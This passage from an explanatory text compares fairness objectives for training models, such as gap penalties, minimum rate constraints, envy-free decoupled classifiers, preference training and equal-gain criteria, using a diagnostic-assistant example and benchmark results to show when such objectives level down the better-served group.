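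A hospital about to adopt an assistant could collect these figures at little extra cost. If it can't introduce the assistant everywhere at once, it could choose at random which clinics get it first, and record patients' ethnicity and final diagnoses at every clinic. Once they all have the assistant, it will be much harder to find out how well group B would have done without it.

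## Building comparative criteria into training

To train a model, a developer chooses a quantity as the objective, and software adjusts the model to minimise that quantity. In ordinary training, the objective is the average error over all the records or, more often, a smoother substitute for it. Every record counts equally, so a group with few records has little influence.

Suppose a developer could build either the original diagnostic assistant, with error rates of 0.10 for group A and 0.25 for group B, or an unbiased one with 0.15 for both. If nine tenths of the records come from group A, the average error is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.115 for the original and 0.15 for the unbiased one. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it produces the original, even if the developer has nothing against group B. If each group supplied half the records, the averages would be 0.175 and 0.15,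 and ordinary training would produce the unbiased assistant.

In this case, the developer could solve the problem by weighting the records so that each group counts equally. In other cases, equal weights still leave a gap between the groups, and the developer may want to add a comparative criterion to the objective. Some of these criteria can make group A worse off without helping group B.

### A penalty or a limit on the gap

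Let *a* and *b* be the error rates for groups A and B, and let the groups count equally. The simplest comparative objective adds a penalty for the gap:

½(a + b) + λ|a − b|

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the gap matters compared with the average error.

Now suppose that nobody can reduce group B's error below 0.25. The developer can still increase group A's. For example, software that tossed a coin for three eighths of group A's patients would have an error rate there of ⅝ × 0.10 + ⅜ × 0.50 = 0.25. With b fixed at 0.25 and a somewhere between 0.10 and 0.25, the objective becomes

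(½ − λ)a + 0.125 + 0.25λ

If λ is less than ½, raising group A's error makes the objective worse, so group A keeps its 90% accuracy. If λ is more than ½, raising group A's error improves the objective until that error reaches 0.25. With λ = 1, for example, the objective is 0.325 for the original assistant and 0.25 for one with 75% accuracy in both groups. Training then lowers group A's accuracy to 75% to match group B's, which is the kind of equality Parfit objected to.

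The threshold equals the better-served group's share of the patients, which is ½ here. If only a fifth of the patients belonged to group A, any λ above 0.2 would level them down. The threshold also depends on how the developer writes the objective. *Decision-Centric Fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version that multiplies the prediction error by 1 − λ and the unfairness by λ. With two equal groups, the threshold in that version is ⅓. A value of λ that was harmless in one project can therefore level down the better-served group in another.

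Instead of a penalty, the developer can set a limit on the accuracy gap, such as 5 percentage points, and choose the model with the lowest average error among those within it. If group B's accuracy can't rise above 75%, group A's must fall to 80%. The limit lowers group A's accuracy only as far as needed to comply, whereas the penalty either leaves it unchanged or lowers it to group B's level. With either method, lowering group A's accuracy narrows the gap as much as raising group B's by the same amount.

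A moderate penalty can still be useful. In the example where nine tenths of the records come from group A, suppose the developer keeps the unequal weights and sets λ to 0.5. The objective is then 0.19 for the original assistant, 0.15 for the unbiased one and 0.25 for the 75/75 one. Training produces the unbiased assistant if that is possible, and otherwise leaves the original unchanged.

Many models give people scores, and an organisation then helps those above some cutoff. To avoid a different kind of needless loss, De Vos and colleagues penalise differences between groups' scores only in the range where the cutoff might fall. If a hospital will never have room for more than the top 10% of patients on a programme, it gains nothing from making the groups' scores match among the other 90%, and doing so could make the scores less accurate.

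### A penalty on the larger error

The developer can avoid rewarding harm to group A by penalising the larger of the two error rates instead of the gap:

½(a + b) + μ max(a, b)

If group B's error is stuck at 0.25, the second term is 0.25μ for every value of a up to 0.25. Group A's error then affects the objective only through the average, so increasing it makes the objective worse, however large μ is.

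This objective is closely related to the gap penalty. For two equal groups, the larger error is the average plus half the gap, as in 0.25 = 0.175 + 0.075. Substituting this into the objective and dividing by 1 + μ gives

½(a + b) + [μ / (2 + 2μ)]|a − b|

The number in square brackets approaches ½ as μ grows, but never reaches it. So penalising the larger error is the same as penalising the gap with a weight that stays below the threshold for levelling down.

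Some developers leave out the average error and minimise only the larger of the two groups' errors. If group B's accuracy can't rise above 75%, a system with 90% accuracy for group A and 75% for group B then ties with one that has 75% for both, since the larger error is 0.25 in each case. Training could end at either. Keeping the average would be better because it breaks the tie in favour of the system with 90% accuracy for group A.

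Group A can still lose under this objective when group B gains. Minimising only the larger error would favour 76% accuracy in both groups over 90% in group A and 75% in group B, so group A would lose 14 points for group B to gain one. With the average included, a mistake in the worse-served group counts 1 + 2μ times as much as one in the other group. The objective then favours 76% in both groups only if μ is above 6.5, which makes a mistake in group B count more than 14 times as much as one in group A. A developer who shares Lippert-Rasmussen's view that harms matter more when they fall on the worse-off could use μ to set how much more.

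### Minimum rates and no-harm conditions

A developer can set a minimum accuracy rate for every group, say 80%, and choose the model with the lowest average error among those that meet it. If nothing can raise group B above 75%, no model qualifies, and the developer has to find better data, lower the minimum or release nothing.

A developer can also keep the gap penalty and add a no-harm condition, but the condition may be worthless with the wrong baseline. With no system, accuracy is 60% for both groups, so a model with 75% accuracy for both easily passes. With λ = 1, training would lower group A's accuracy to 75%, from the 90% it gets under ordinary training, and the hospital could truthfully say that neither group was worse off than before. The same model fails if the baseline is the ordinarily trained model.

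The stricter baseline also rules out some defensible choices, such as 80/80, which someone who gives extra weight to the worse-off group might prefer to 90/75. A weaker rule would reject a model only if another available model is at least as good for both groups and better for one. This rule excludes 75/75, since 90/75 is available, but permits 80/80.

The table shows what each objective produces when λ and μ are both 1, assuming the developer can build the original assistant or any version that is worse for group A. In the last column, the developer can also build an assistant with 80% accuracy for both groups.

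| What the developer minimises | Result if B can't exceed 75% | Result if 80/80 is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 90/75 | 90/75 |
| Average error plus the gap | 75/75 | 80/80 |
| Average error, with a gap of at most 5 points | 80/75 | 80/80 |
| Average error plus the larger error | 90/75 | 80/80 |
| Average error, with at least 80% accuracy for each group | No model qualifies | 80/80 |
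| Average error plus the gap, with neither group worse off than with no system | 75/75 | 80/80 |
| Average error plus the gap, with neither group worse off than under the ordinary model | 90/75 | 90/75 |

### Why fairness software levels down

Developers rarely intend to make anyone worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that levelling down results from requiring equality and then choosing the most accurate model that provides it. Equal opportunity requires only that the model find the same share of cancers in each group, so 60% satisfies it as well as 90%. The changes that reduce accuracy least are to predictions for patients in both groups whose diagnosis was already doubtful.

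Suppose a program flags anyone whose chance of cancer is above 50%. Each group has the same number of cancers, but the program finds a smaller share of them in group B. It can narrow the gap by flagging a patient in group B who has a 45% chance. This finds 0.45 cancers on average and lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.10 (from 0.55 to 0.45), a loss of about 0.22 correct answers per extra cancer found. Once such patients run out, the program might have to flag people with a 10% chance, which loses 8 correct answers per cancer found. It can also narrow the gap by no longer flagging a patient in group A who has a 55% chance, which loses only about 0.18 correct answers per cancer missed. Missing a cancer in group A narrows the gap as much as finding one in group B, so software trained to narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy will miss some cancers in group A that it would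 otherwise have found.

Mittelstadt and his co-authors imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. Its developers could first reclassify borderline cases among black patients as high risk. This would cause more false alarms but miss fewer cancers, which is worthwhile because a missed cancer is much worse. At some point, further false alarms would become unacceptable. If a gap remained, the developers could close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. Those patients would lose their follow-up care, and no black patient would gain any. According to the paper, many fairness methods close gaps this way.

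The three authors also ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They used Fairlearn to equalise three different rates, one at a time, for men and women in a set of American census records. Each time, the rate rose for the group that had been behind and fell for the other. The same happened in an IBM example using German credit records. Fairness reports usually give only the size of the gap, so a developer reading one wouldn't know that anybody had lost. These runs do not prove that the losses were avoidable, as the paper acknowledges. Proving that would require a method that achieves equality without them.

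Sometimes the method lowers performance on purpose. Hardt and colleagues' technique for achieving equalised odds can use two cutoffs for a group and choose between them at random for patients who score in between. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, object that this can worsen predictions for the better-served group until they are as bad as the other group's. It also means that two identical patients can get different diagnoses. They think levelling down may be justifiable when resources are limited. If an employer can interview only ten people, rejecting a qualified applicant from one group frees a place for someone from another. But making a disease harder to detect in group A does nothing for group B. (If treatment is scarce too, missing cases in group A could free places for group B, though a hospital could ration treatment more sensibly than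 by misdiagnosing people.)

Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Mittelstadt and his co-authors describe how Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. They suggest that developers could withhold a model's good performance for one group, so that nobody could sell the model until it worked for all. This seems hard to defend for a diagnostic assistant that is ready for use, because patients would get worse diagnoses in the meantime, whereas the couples in Oregon only had to wait.

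### Levelling up with minimum rates

As an alternative, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes "minimum rate constraints". The developer decides which rate matters, such as the share of ill patients the system finds, and looks for the most accurate model that reaches a given minimum rate in every group. Lowering the rate for the better-served group does not by itself help to meet the minimum, so it can be justified only if it is needed to raise another group's rate.

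The three researchers tested the idea on the census records by predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, with separate cutoffs for men and women. As they raised the minimum share of positive predictions, the women's share rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. This achieved equality without any loss to the men, but it produced more mistakes overall than an ordinary parity rule, which could make fewer by lowering the men's rate. The published curves come from the records used for training, so the results for new people would be less tidy.

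Minimum rates can help group B even if its accuracy is stuck at 75%. Suppose group B has 50 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, and the assistant correctly identifies 30 of the ill and 45 of the healthy. The hospital then requires it to find at least 80% of ill patients, so the developer lowers the cutoff for group B, which flags 20 more people, 10 of them ill. The assistant now correctly identifies 40 of the ill and 35 of the healthy, so it is still right about 75 of the 100. But if missing a disease does five times as much damage as a false alarm, the total damage has fallen from 105 units to 65.

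This also causes 10 more false alarms, and Mittelstadt and his co-authors accept that levelling up may require more scans and more staff. An assistant that reported the disease in everyone would meet any minimum detection rate, so the hospital would also need to limit false alarms.

### Models that each group would choose

Economists who study how to divide goods often ask whether anyone would rather have somebody else's share. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, apply this test to developers who use a different model for each group. Under their criterion of preferred treatment, no group should get more good outcomes from another group's model than from its own:

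benefit to g from g's model ≥ benefit to g from h's model, for all groups g and h

The preferred impact criterion requires that each group do at least as well as it would under some model that treats the groups equally. To meet this criterion, the developer first trains the equal model and records each group's benefit, then looks for the most accurate model that gives no group less.

If 75/75 is the only equal assistant possible, the original assistant satisfies preferred impact, since group A does better than it would under 75/75 and group B does just as well. If the developer could have built 85/85, the original fails because group B would have been better off with that assistant. A strict parity rule does not distinguish between these cases. However, the developer chooses the equal model for the comparison, and passing would mean very little if the developer chose 75/75 when 85/85 was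 possible.

Zafar and colleagues usually count a positive decision as the benefit. This suits loans better than diagnoses, where a positive result may be a false alarm. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, use accuracy instead, with medicine in mind, and set two conditions. If R is the error rate for group g, they are

R(g's own model) ≤ R(a shared model that ignores groups)

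R(g's own model) ≤ R(any other group's model)

"Fairness without Harm: Decoupled Classifiers with Preference Guarantees" proposes training models so that each group prefers its own model to a shared one that ignores group membership (rationality) and to any other group's model (envy-freeness). In one of the paper's examples, two yes-or-no facts about each person predict the outcome in both groups, but in opposite directions. A separate model for each group is wrong 33% of the time. A shared model follows the slightly larger group, and is wrong 33% of the time for that group and 67% for the other. Requiring the shared model to be equally accurate for both groups would make it wrong 50% of the time for each, so both would prefer separate models.

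Checking for envy-freeness during training would reveal whether a developer had given group B a cheaper model even though group A's model would have diagnosed group B's patients better. A treatment test checks for the same problem after training.

A separate model can serve a group poorly when the group has few records, because the model may learn chance patterns in the data. Ustun and colleagues prove that with enough records, a group that prefers its model in training is very likely to prefer it for new patients too. But if the model's advantage over the alternatives is half as large, their guarantee requires four times as many records. Their procedure therefore begins with one shared model and splits it by one trait at a time, such as sex or age. It then uses set-aside records to discard splits that would leave a group worse off.

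Preference-based criteria have several limitations. Zafar and colleagues point out that some members of a group may fare worse under the model that the group as a whole prefers. The criteria also set no limit on the accuracy gap between groups. If group B's own model is 75% accurate and a shared one would be 72% accurate for them, the criteria give group B no grounds for complaint, even if group A gets 90% accuracy. The criteria can miss neglect too. If a developer never collected enough records from group B, both the shared and the separate model would be poor for that group, so comparing them would not reveal the missing records. Finally, anyone who thinks people have a right not to have their ethnicity considered will object to separate models however well they work.

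### When nobody recorded the groups

Hospitals often remove details such as ethnicity from records before sharing them. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) try to satisfy Ustun and colleagues' conditions without such information. Their method trains one model to sort people into groups and a separate model to make predictions for each group. The training objective rewards each group's gain from using its own model instead of a shared one, plus its average gain from using its own model instead of the other groups' models. The groups are not fixed in advance, so training can form whichever ones increase these gains.

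Cai and colleagues compared the method with a shared model and with separate models for recognisable groups, such as men and women. Their five datasets covered incomes, reoffending (two sets), credit and bank marketing. The new method was the most accurate on all five. On the German credit records, which cover only 1,000 people, it was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the shared model and 65.9% for separate models for men and women. The low score for separate models supports the warning about splitting small datasets. The researchers also measured how often a person's assigned model did at least as well for that person as every alternative. On this measure, the new method beat separate models on four of the five datasets. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings for each dataset to get the best score on the same measure.

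The main drawback is that the groups the software invents may not match ethnic groups. If it sorts patients by some mixture of age, symptoms and postcode, members of ethnic group B may end up in all of its groups. Each invented group could then be better off than under a shared model while group B was worse off, and nobody could check this without ethnicity in the records.

### Trying the methods on images

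*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation*, the source of the no-harm condition in the earlier discussion of metrics, also tests many of these objectives in practice. Its benchmark, NH-Fair (for "no harm"), uses seven image datasets: four of people, two of skin disease, and one of birds against different backgrounds. Tan and colleagues spent more than 10,000 hours of processor time tuning the methods, including ordinary training, which earlier studies had often used with little tuning.

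They then put each method's model in one of four zones by comparing its accuracy in two groups with that of the best ordinary model.

| Zone | Better-served group | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Gains | Gains |
| Sub-optimal | Loses | Gains |
| Degradation | Loses | Loses |
| Unwanted | Gains | Loses |

Most of the special fairness methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. A penalty on the gap never reached the optimal zone when tested on new images, and left both groups worse off on five of the seven datasets. On one set of skin lesions, it narrowed the gap between younger and older patients from 4.1 points to 3.1, but the score for the worse-served age group fell from 84.7 to 82.6. (The score is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one.)

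More surprisingly, a method that minimises the worst group's error did nearly as badly, helping both groups on one dataset and harming both on five. In theory, that objective gives no reason to harm anyone. But a model trained to do well on the worst-served group's training images may not do well on new ones, especially if the group has few training images. Using a separate model for each group also helped both on only one dataset.

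The most successful method, which was not designed for fairness, made random changes to the training images so that the model saw more variety. It was in the optimal zone on all seven datasets, and Tan and colleagues recommend trying it first. In their results, however, the gap in accuracy widened on five of the seven, though on two of those by less than a tenth of a point. On the same skin lesions, the score for the better-served age group rose by almost a point while the other group's stayed at 84.7. The benchmark's best method therefore often gave more help to the group that was already ahead. This is a good reason to report both groups' results, since "no harm" and "a wider gap" are each incomplete descriptions.

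Two other recent works give reasons to test a fairness objective before relying on it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off. Tavory, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Yielding Fairness*, studied systems that block risky accounts. They penalised blocks that another reasonable rule would not have made, either equally for everyone or more heavily for some groups. Adjusting the penalty by group narrowed the gap in complaints in some cases, but across ten data sources it had no statistically significant average advantage over the equal penalty.

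Bigger models don't remove the need for a good objective. Tan and colleagues also tested models that give written answers to questions about images, without training them for the task. In the older LLaVA-1.6 family, going from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised average accuracy across five datasets from 68.2% to 70.8%. The worse-served groups gained less than a point, and the average gap grew from 3.9 points to 7.3. In the Gemma 3 family, however, the largest model had a much smaller gap than the smallest model.

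### Paired prompts and preference training

For a language model, the developer can take a request, rewrite it so that only the user's dialect or apparent group changes, and penalise any difference between the two replies. The objective is

average error + λ × (difference between the replies)

The difference within each pair could be measured by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each possible reply. For Amazon's shopping assistant, a pair could be the same product question with and without the verb "to be". The assistant got 6% of the questions wrong when they included the verb and 69% when they didn't.

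An assistant that got both versions wrong equally often would satisfy this objective, just as it would satisfy a gap penalty. But the developer can prevent this by keeping the reply to the standard question fixed and training only the other reply to match it. This improves the other reply, provided the fixed one is better. The developer can check which reply is better by reading the label if the question is whether a jacket is machine washable, but a doctor might have to decide between two replies about a symptom.

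The two requests in each pair must also deserve the same answer, so the developer would have to leave out questions about symptoms that differ between the groups.

Preference training raises the question of whose preferences count. In this kind of training, people see two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce more replies like those they picked. A common objective for each comparison is

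−log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply))

Here r is a score for the quality of a reply, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. The objective is low when the preferred reply has a much higher score. Ordinary training averages the objective over all comparisons, so a group that supplies few comparisons has little influence, like the group with few medical records.

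The developer can protect the worst-served group by calculating the average loss for each group separately and minimising the largest. Suppose 80% of users in group A prefer brief replies and 70% of those in group B prefer detailed ones. If most comparisons come from group A, the model will learn to be brief, which suits 80% of group A but only 30% of group B. If the developer instead maximises the satisfaction of the less satisfied group, and the model can't tell users apart, the best it can do is to be brief half the time. That suits 50% of each group, which is a gain of 20 percentage points for group B and a loss of 30 for group A.

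A model that adapted to its users could do better. If it were brief with group A and detailed with group B, it would suit 80% of group A and 70% of group B, and neither group would prefer the other's version. But it would have to infer each user's group, and it would still annoy the 30% of group B who like brief replies. Asking each user how much detail she wants would be simpler and could suit almost everyone without using anyone's ethnicity.

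Protecting the worst-served group can also waste effort if its members disagree. Suppose people in group B are evenly split about most replies. No model could predict their choices well, so group B's average would stay high whatever the developer did. Training to reduce only the largest average would keep focusing on group B and miss possible improvements for group A. This is the same problem as the disease with fainter signs. The developer could reduce it by measuring how far each group is from its best possible result, or at least by keeping the overall average in the objective.

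### Training for equal gains

All the comparative objectives so far concern where the groups end up. To compare gains instead, let a₀ and b₀ be the groups' error rates without the system. Their gains are a₀ − a and b₀ − b, and the objective with a penalty on the gain gap is

½(a + b) + λ|(a₀ − a) − (b₀ − b)|

If the groups start at the same level, a₀ and b₀ cancel out, and this penalty is the same as the penalty on the level gap. For the diagnostic assistant, it has the same threshold of ½ and the same tendency to level down.

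If the groups start at different levels, the penalty can hurt the group that is further behind. Suppose the assistant raises accuracy from 80% to 90% in group A, where it can't go any higher, and from 40% to 70% in group B. Group B has gained 20 points more than group A. With λ above ½, the objective is lowest when both groups gain 10 points, which leaves group B at 50%, 20 points below what it could have reached.

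The developer could reward the smallest gain instead of penalising the difference, and minimise

½(a + b) − μ min(a₀ − a, b₀ − b)

Reducing a larger gain does not raise the smallest one, so this never rewards levelling down. But in the same example it would give extra weight to group A, which gained less only because it started so far ahead. Measuring each group's gain as a share of the largest gain possible for that group would avoid this.

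Cai and colleagues' objective already includes the gain over a shared model. The developer can easily calculate this gain by running both models on the same records. To calculate the gain over having no system at all, the developer needs to know how people would have fared without one.

This requires only two extra numbers, a₀ and b₀, but they are easy to get wrong. Suppose a hospital estimates them from old records, in which a misdiagnosis appears only if the patient came back. If a quarter of group B's misdiagnosed patients never came back, the group's recorded error would be 0.30 instead of 0.40. Group B's gain would then look like 5 points instead of 15, even if the developer measured the assistant's errors perfectly.

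Current records may not help either. Tavory and colleagues note that when a system blocks an account, nobody observes what would have happened if it had let the account through. Similarly, once a doctor has seen the assistant's suggestion, the hospital can't find out what she would have said without it. The hospital could ask doctors to enter a diagnosis first, as Groh and colleagues did in their experiment on skin disease, but that takes time, and a doctor who knows that help is coming may not try as hard.

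Even good baseline figures would not be enough to train for equal gains, because patients' gains depend on what doctors do with the assistant's suggestions, as the skin disease experiment showed. The error rates a and b in the objective should therefore be those of doctors using the assistant. These rates change whenever the assistant does, and nobody can run a new trial after each of the many thousands of adjustments made during training. The developer could use data from one trial to simulate how doctors respond, and train the assistant against that simulation. But if the simulated doctors trusted suggestions about group B's patients more than real doctors do, the gains would be equal only in the simulation, so the finished assistant would still need its own trial.
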